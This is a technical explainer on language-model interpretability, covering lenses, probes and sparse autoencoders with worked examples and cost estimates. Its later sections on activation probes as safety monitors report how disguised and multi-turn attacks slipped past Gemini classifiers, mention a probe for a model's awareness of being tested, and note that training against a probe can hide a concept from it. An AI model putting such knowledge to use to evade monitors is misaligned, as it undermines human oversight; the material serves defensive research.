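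The lens treats each state as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged, which *U-Space* (2026) describes as approximating those layers by the identity. The approximation is reasonable near the output, where few updates remain, but earlier layers need not use the output's coordinates. Suppose the later layers in the example swap the two coordinates by adding (−6, 6) to (7, 1). The final vector is (1, 7), and the model predicts "them" with 71.8% probability, although the lens read the earlier state as "Mary".

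The lens also shows only the next-token predictions at each position. At the final "to" of the running prompt, it can show the layer at which "Mary" scores higher than "John". At the second "John", the model may encode that the name is a repeat, which later heads could use to choose "Mary". But the next word there is "gave", so the lens could easily miss that information.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly released language models. Even where it seemed to work, its readings were hard to interpret because features can change their representation from layer to layer, which they call representational drift. Their tuned lens corrects for this with a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

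$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output distribution, so it needs text but no labels. In the two-dimensional example, the map could learn to swap the coordinates, and the reading would then be "them". In one demonstration on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the logit lens did not.

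For GPT-2 small, the maps for 11 layers have about 6.5 million weights. Most of the training compute goes into the unembedding, because every token needs a prediction at every layer. Training on a million tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, eight times as many as running the model on the same text.

Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it can miss intermediate steps. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a middle layer may represent "spider", but the tuned lens is trained to output "8" and can learn to do so from anything in the layer's state that correlates with that answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" in this way, and they found it less useful than the plain logit lens for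 inspecting internal computation.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what a state tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. (The "global workspace" of their title comes from a theory of human consciousness, but the lens does not depend on that theory.)

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per small change in one number of an earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over 1,000 prompts, over source positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

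$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The reading is then $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. In the two-dimensional example, $J_\ell$ swaps the coordinates, so the J-lens gives "them".

Averaging over contexts separates a state's general tendency to produce a word from its effect in one context. A state that represents "spider" raises the score of "8" after a question about legs, but across many contexts it is more likely to raise the score of "spider". The average is still a linear summary of a nonlinear network. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically why the average can approximate the best possible reading and analyses how nonlinearity distorts it.

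For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and answered 49. In the J-lens ranking, 21 reached the top first, then 42, and finally 49, which is the order the calculation requires. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer.

Such readings are informative only in part of the network, which Barez and colleagues put at about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes another limit, which is that the J-lens has only one direction for each vocabulary token. A concept such as photoperiodism, whose name takes several tokens, might appear only as "photo", which could also refer to photography.

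Fitting the J-lens takes far more computation than using it. According to *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis*, each prompt needs one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream, or 768 for GPT-2 small. With 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, this takes about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ operations, about 32 times as many as the corpus run that collects top-activating examples for every neuron. On a model with 100 billion parameters and a residual stream of 12,288 dimensions, the same procedure would take about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Once the matrices are fitted, each reading on GPT-2 small takes about 1.5% more operations than a logit-lens reading.

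### Testing the readings by intervention

If the model really uses "spider" on the way to "8", replacing it with another animal should change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging one concept for another inside the residual stream. They took the two J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" as the columns of a matrix $V$, calculated how much of each the state contained, and swapped the two amounts:

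$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

Here $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, extracts the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The part of the state perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

On 50 two-step factual questions of this kind, the swap made the expected new answer the top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network, at the median, than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs. It is also evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector already contains some "8", so that swapping the animals also swaps the answers.

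Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-lens finds the part of a representation that affects the model's answers. They averaged the activations from several prompts that implied the same concept, then split the average into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part held only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-lens components at their original values, so most of its effect seems to pass through directions that the J-lens can read.

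In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and did one of four tasks: name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

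The J-lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some record of line length, yet the J-lens showed no numbers. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters a line contained, and swapping them changed the answer. A word's absence from the J-lens output is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the J-lens finds the variables a model works with but doesn't show how the model computes them.

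### Corrections for noisy gradients

Backpropagation from the output to an early layer passes through every layer between them, and errors can accumulate on the way. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, suspected that this explained the noise in the J-lens's early readings. Their R-lens leaves the forward pass alone and changes three rules in the backward pass, at almost no extra cost:

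- It treats the rescaling factor in normalisation as a constant.
- It replaces the slope of the nonlinear function with the ratio of output to input. For SiLU at an input of 2, this gives 0.88 instead of 1.09.
- It divides the credit for a product between the two factors. Multiplying each factor by its ordinary gradient would credit both factors of 3 × 4 with the full 12, or 24 in total, whereas the R-lens credits each with 6.

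The researchers checked how often an expected but unstated word appeared among a lens's top ten words. Their tests included two-step facts, non-English prompts, misspellings and rhyming couplets. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested, and its advantage grew with model size. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. In a causal test on 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept generally reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction.

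The improvement may depend on the task. *U-Space*, which studies when and why language models become uncertain, compared the two lenses on its own task and found no gain in early layers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address another cause of noise in the J-lens, which weights all source positions equally although some contribute very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens, published in October 2026, groups similar activations at each layer, fits a Jacobian to each group and combines the groups with learned weights, which mostly discard bad groups. It also adopts the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious words. The grouping should need few extra backward passes, because each pass already returns a separate gradient for every source position. The result is still one matrix per layer.

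Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens reveals intermediate variables more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens across their evaluations. Anthropic asks readers to treat the update as preliminary. Comparisons based on independent tests would be more convincing, and mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark built for such lenses.

For GPT-2 small, the newer lenses may not be worth the extra computation. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. At the first of these layers, the J-lens ranked it 11,184th out of 50,257 tokens. The J-lens also did worse on a task where its theory predicted it would do better. The replication fitted the lens on far fewer sequences than the 1,000 in the original work, but increasing the number from 30 to 150 made almost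 no difference. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better than the logit lens at only one of 23 layers. Small models may not have the kind of intermediate representation that the J-lens finds in Claude, or they may need a better fit. In either case, the logit lens is the sensible first choice for the running prompt.

### Descriptions in sentences

All these lenses return a list of tokens. Other methods use a language model to describe an activation in ordinary language, which can express ideas that no single token covers.

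Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training. As Barez and colleagues explain, the researcher copies an activation from one run into a second run whose prompt encourages the model to describe it in words. With the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", for example, the activation replaces the model's internal state at the question mark, and the model continues the pattern by naming what the activation represents. On GPT-2 small, a 12-token prompt and a 20-token answer take about 8 billion operations. Describing all 15 positions at 11 layers takes about 1.3 trillion, roughly 100 times as many as reading them with the logit lens. The copied activation may be unlike the states that normally occur at that point in the model, which can distort the description.

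LatentQA trains a model to describe activations, using examples that each contain an activation, a question about it and an answer. In one example, the activation comes from an instruction to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and the answer describes a reply with an air of self-assured victory. A commercial language model writes the instructions and the question-answer pairs, which saves human labelling but adds the cost of running that model. Training a describer the size of GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens would take about $7.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, over four times as many as fitting the J-lens. A describer trained on too few kinds of examples may memorise superficial links between activations and answers. Two successors from 2026, Predictive Concept Decoders and Activation Oracles, use more varied training data to reduce this problem.

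More varied data does not stop the describer from guessing. An activation from the spider prompt may contain enough of the original text for the describer to reconstruct "the animal that spins webs" and infer "spider" from it. The description would then be correct even if the original model had never identified the animal. Barez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found this problem to be severe and widespread in existing describers.

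Language models can also guess even when they have experimental results to work from. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 several tools, including the logit lens, and asked it to explain the parts of six published circuits. Its explanations seemed competitive with those of human researchers. But the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could infer others from superficial cues.

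A researcher can test a describer by replacing the spider representation in an activation with an ant representation, then giving the describer the edited activation. If the model's answer to the question about legs changes to "6" but the description still mentions a spider, the describer is probably relying on the surrounding text and not on the part of the state that determines the answer.

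## Probes trained on activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to test for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. The model's own weights stay fixed during this training. Lenses and describers, by contrast, give open-ended readings of an activation. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe can look directly for information that the logit lens could easily miss, such as whether GPT-2 small encodes at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. It converts the residual stream $h$ at that position into a probability:

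$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}h + b)}}$$

The 768 weights in $w$ define a direction, and $b$ sets how far along it a state must lie before the probe classifies the name as a repeat.

To get training data, the researcher fills sentence templates with names. In half of the prompts the person who gives the drink has already appeared, and in the other half that person is new. The program that fills the templates also writes the labels, $y = 1$ for a repeat and $y = 0$ for a new name. The researcher runs GPT-2 small on every prompt, stores $h$ at the giver's name after a chosen layer, and fits $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression, which minimises the cross-entropy loss:

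$$L = -\sum_i \left[y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\right]$$

Researchers then need to test the probe on prompts outside its training data. A random split makes this test too easy because the same names and templates would appear in both the training and test sets. Holding out some names shows whether the probe has learned to detect repetition or particular names. Testing on a new template, such as a dialogue, shows whether the probe still works when the prompt format changes. Researchers often train a probe at each of several layers and use separate validation data to choose among them.

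A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract one class's average activation from the other's, $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. This needs no optimisation, but it ignores how activations vary within each class. Suppose a two-dimensional state is $(1 + n, n)$ for repeated names and $(-1 + n, n)$ for new ones, where $n$ is an unrelated quantity with an average of zero. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, and a probe along it makes mistakes whenever $n$ is large enough to change the sign of the first coordinate. Logistic regression can find the direction $(1, -1)$, which cancels $n$ and separates the classes perfectly.

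For changing the model's state, however, the difference of means is better in this example. Adding $(2, 0)$ to the state for a new name gives exactly the state for a repeated one, whereas moving along $(1, -1)$ also changes the second coordinate. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports a similar pattern for language models' representations of true and false statements. Directions from class means generalised about as well as those from other probes, and intervening along them had more effect on the model's outputs.

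### Computation and labels

The GPT-2 small probe has 769 parameters. Running it takes about 1,500 operations per token, compared with about 250 million for the model. Fitting it, even with a thousand passes over 10,000 stored activations, takes only about 0.1% as many operations as collecting those activations from 15-token prompts. The stored activations fill 31 megabytes.

Labels usually take far more work to produce when no template can supply them. To label whether requests would help with a cyberattack, for example, someone has to read each one. At one minute per example, 10,000 labels take 167 hours. A language model can do this instead, but a model with 10 billion active parameters, reading 200 tokens per example including instructions, needs about $4 \times 10^{16}$ operations to label all 10,000. That is over 1,000 times as many as collecting the activations requires.

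### Information that the model may not use

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) lists low computational cost among the strengths of probes and the lack of causal guarantees among their weaknesses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode properties they do not need. They used training sets in which the property could not help. In one, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the right answer.

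A powerful enough probe may also work out the property itself from other information in the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these arbitrary tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

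$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe trained on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but 5.4 points more selective on the second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

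Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but researchers dispute what they measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they hardly resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, even though the study's other evidence suggested that it learned little by itself. The study therefore questions the assumption that activations cannot contain random labels. An activation that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up its random tag.

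High selectivity still does not show that the model uses the property. To test that, the researcher can remove the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For a single probe direction, removal is a projection:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{w^{\top}w}\,w$$

After the researcher removes one direction, a new probe may still find the property along another, so the researcher keeps training probes and removing the directions they use until a new probe does no better than guessing. The rest of the model then runs on the edited activations. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), they removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. Removing many directions can damage the activations whatever those directions encode, so they also removed the same number of random directions for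 comparison. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean that BERT relied on the property.

A lack of effect after removal does not settle the matter either. Linear projection can leave a nonlinear trace of the property that later layers can still use. A complementary test keeps the property but changes its value, by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to $h$. In the running example, the researcher could make the second "John" look like a new name and check whether the preference for "Mary" shrinks. (Some later methods search for such directions by training on the effects of interventions.)

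### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a good model for testing probes because the rules of the game determine the correct labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by flipping them. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training on about 20 million generated games, it almost always predicted a legal move.

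It might have done so by tracking the board or by learning patterns in the move lists. To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white. A program can replay every game, so the labels needed no human work. Linear probes were wrong on about 20% of squares even at the best layer, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong on about a quarter of squares when trained on an untrained network's activations, so the accurate probes were not simply working out the board from the moves.

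Li and colleagues then used the probes to edit the model's record of the board. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour, and let the model continue. Its predictions mostly matched the legal moves on the edited board, with about 0.1 errors per board, compared with about 2.7 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the model uses its record of the board to choose moves.

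Earlier results also suggested that the Othello model represented the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this impression came from labelling discs by colour. Linear probes trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent were over 99% accurate in later layers. If the model stores +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, then +1 means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so no fixed weight can convert the number into a colour. Adding a probe direction to the activations changed the model's moves without gradient descent.

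A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, or even that it is represented nonlinearly, because the model may organise the same information around a distinction the researcher did not label.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

Whether the model uses the property a probe detects matters less when a company uses the probe only as an alarm, provided the probe keeps working on real data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) describes probes for finding conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated and labelled about 8,000 training examples. The researchers fitted the probes to layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets that included medical notes and messages about mental health.

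A conversation has many tokens, so a probe has to combine their activations $a_s$. The version that the researchers chose, an attention probe, learns one vector $\theta_q$ that determines how much each token counts and another, $\theta_v$, that scores it:

$$f = \sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta_v^{\top}a_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{\theta_q^{\top}a_s}}{\sum_r e^{\theta_q^{\top}a_r}}$$

A probe trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time, about as well as separate language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B itself to judge the conversations did better, at 93% in one comparison and 97% in another.

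At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would flag about 430 conversations correctly and 10,000 wrongly out of a million. The researchers therefore recommend probes as a first filter. Running a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor on only the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain worked as well as running it on all of them.

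By the paper's formulas, an 8-billion-parameter monitor takes about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many as the attention probe's 16,000. The probe's figure seems to count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, so the ratio is probably nearer 500,000. The comparison assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already running to answer the user. Running it solely to supply activations would take 140 billion operations per token, almost nine times as many as the 8-billion-parameter monitor.

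Fitting a probe took at most two hours on one graphics processor, and storing 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations cost under $10 a month. Labelling with GPT-4o saved human work, but McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's definition of high stakes. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases, which probably made the tests easier than real traffic. Training the probe on as few as 32 additional labelled examples from the same source as the test data improved it markedly, and with more examples it outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned monitors the same extra training.

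Some of the probe's mistakes suggest that it relied partly on individual words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language, such as "responsible money laundering", could make it miss real problems.

### Long prompts and attacks on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. They used 3,175 training examples, nearly all of them short. The test data included harmful requests inside code-filled prompts that were often close to a million tokens long. The table gives error rates for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the requests.

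| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
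| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe misses almost every long attack because averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal. If a 50-token request scores 5 per token and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1, the average is −0.9997. The linear probe's training settings suited larger probes, which may have weakened it, but the attention probe failed in much the same way. Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but then any harmless token can raise a false alarm. Even if each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, 900,000 tokens would produce at least one false alarm 59% of the time. Averaging within short windows and then taking the highest average reduces both problems.

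Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs using a language model, tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that had a similar overall error rate when trained only on short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues combine the errors into one score, where lower is better and false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. Their chosen probe, which uses 10-token windows, scored 2.64%, while prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%. They claim in places that their probes outperform language models, but these figures do not support that claim for the chosen probe, and the margins of error are wide. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Using the probe and referring about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using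 either alone, again with wide margins. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini products.

Neither approach reliably caught deliberately disguised attacks. When another Gemini model rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. In conversations that became harmful over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. The probe did better than Flash on a collection of known tricks for evading safeguards, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%.

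All these probes detect properties that a monitor could in principle recognise from the text. McKenzie and colleagues describe it as an open question whether some safety-relevant states can be detected only from activations. One candidate is a model's awareness that it is being tested. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic's linear probe for this awareness indicated it in 8 to 17% of cases on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Labels for this state are especially hard to obtain because a model can behave the same way whether or not it represents the situation as a test.

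Astral Codex Ten warns against penalising a model during training whenever a probe detects an unwanted concept. If the concept helps the model earn reward, training can move it to a direction the probe does not cover. The probe would then miss the concept even though the model still used it.

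## Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns thousands or millions of directions from unlabelled activations. Researchers then work out what those directions stand for. A probe, by contrast, can find a direction only for a property that the researcher has already thought of and can label.

The method assumes that an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a much larger set:

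$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $z_i$ is its strength on this input, and $b$ is a constant. The researcher observes only $h$ and has to find everything else. When there are more directions than dimensions, the same vector has many decompositions. For example, the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero, so the vector $(2, 0)$ equals twice the first direction, and also three times the first plus one each of the other two. The method favors the decomposition with the fewest active directions, which is reasonable if most features are absent from most inputs.

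Signal processing researchers have long studied this problem under the name "dictionary learning". Many of their algorithms search for the best decomposition of each vector separately, which is too slow for billions of activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose an SAE partly because it can handle datasets of that size. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model could not access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so its ability to separate features should be similar to the model's own.

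### Encoder, latents and decoder

An SAE has one hidden layer, whose units are the latents. An encoder computes the latents from the activation, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$. For GPT-2 small's residual stream, an SAE with 24,576 latents expands 768 numbers to 24,576, nearly all of them zero on any one token, and then rebuilds the 768. Training minimises

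$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, discourages active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number stays the same when a latent changes slightly, so it gives gradient descent no useful signal. An SAE could halve the L1 penalty without making the latents any sparser, by halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1 or by including the length in the penalty.

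Suppose an SAE has the three directions above, and its encoder uses the same directions with no bias. For $h = (2, 0)$, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns exactly $(2, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the error is 0 and the penalty is 0.8, for a total loss of 0.8. Lowering the first latent to 1.8 raises the error to 0.04 but cuts the penalty to 0.72, for a total of 0.76. Training therefore favours 1.8 although the feature's true strength is 2, a systematic underestimation called shrinkage.

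If the first feature has strength 2 and the second has strength 1, then $h = (1.5, 0.87)$. The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only the first latent is active and the SAE misses the second feature. Nearly perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions interfere much less than these three, but some interference remains.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The main variants differ in how they keep the latents sparse. The L1 penalty is simple and works with gradient descent, but it also shrinks the latents' activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used it on a commercial Anthropic model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and believed that this shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

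A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so training can minimise reconstruction error alone. With $k = 1$ in the first example above, the best value for the active latent is 2 instead of 1.8. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK for this reason. The researcher also chooses $k$ instead of tuning $\lambda$. According to Barez and colleagues, $k$ is commonly between 32 and 150.

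A drawback of TopK autoencoders is that they use the same number of latents for every token, whether it is a comma or a technical term. BatchTopK instead sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and an average of 32 latents each, it keeps the 32,000 largest values in the batch, regardless of which tokens they belong to.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\tau_i$:

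$$z_i = a_i \, [\,a_i > \tau_i\,]$$

Here $a_i$ is the encoder's output before the threshold, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If $\tau_i$ is 1, an output of 0.9 becomes 0 and an output of 3 stays 3. The threshold removes weak activations without shrinking strong ones, and the number of active latents can vary from token to token. But because the output jumps at the threshold, $\tau_i$ can't be learned with ordinary gradients, so training uses an approximate gradient. JumpReLU also requires the most tuning. Barez and colleagues report that it has given the best reconstruction at equal sparsity, although better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

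### Training cost on GPT-2 small

An SAE with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small's residual stream has

$$2 \times 768 \times 24{,}576 \approx 38 \text{ million weights,}$$

half in the encoder and half in the decoder. At six operations per weight per token, training on a billion tokens takes about $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Running GPT-2 small on the same text takes another $2.5 \times 10^{17}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ if the SAE reads the stream after layer 8 and the run stops there. With full runs of the model, the total is $4.7 \times 10^{17}$, about 28 times as many as fitting the J-lens. A graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish in about 80 minutes.

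SAEs for all 12 layers can share one run of the model, and together they take about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The training program can keep a rolling buffer of activations instead of storing them all at once. A buffer of ten million vectors, for example, fills 31 gigabytes.

An SAE can be trained without labels, but its latents have to be labelled before they are used. At the prices assumed earlier for automated neuron labels, describing 24,576 latents costs about $8, and checking the descriptions by simulation costs about $49 in input tokens. A labelling model with 10 billion active parameters would need about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, over six times as many as training the SAE. A person who spent five minutes on each latent would need about 2,000 hours.

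### From 512 neurons to Gemma 3

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 latents. By the six-operations rule, training that SAE took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, close to the GPT-2 small example, and training the largest took about $6.4 \times 10^{18}$.

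Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, using the residual stream halfway through the model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so the number of operations cannot be calculated. Even at GPT-2 small's width, an SAE with 34 million latents would need about 52 billion weights, over 400 times as many as GPT-2 small has.

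Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained some comparison SAEs on six passes over 6.4 billion tokens, 38 times as much training as in the GPT-2 small example.

Few academic groups can afford to train SAEs for every layer of a large model. Google DeepMind therefore published a ready-made set, described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). It contains JumpReLU SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model, and for selected layers of the 27-billion version. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, related networks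 that imitate an MLP block's computation.

With a published set of SAEs, Google does the training once, and each user only has to run the model and the SAE. In the GPT-2 small example, running the SAE takes 75 million operations per token, which adds about 30% to the model's own computation. Users are limited to the publisher's choice of layers, latents and training text unless they train new SAEs.

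### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known latent comes from the largest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. Nearly all its strongest activations are on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and some weaker ones are on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. It also activates on descriptions of the bridge in Russian, Greek, Vietnamese and other languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

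Templeton and colleagues then forced the latent to a chosen value $c$ while the model ran. They kept the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so the change amounts to moving the activation along a single direction:

$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

When the researchers set $c$ to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction therefore affects the output in a way that fits its label. But ten times the normal maximum is far outside the model's usual range, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how the model uses the direction in ordinary text. The researchers also chose this latent for its simple meaning and did not present it as typical.

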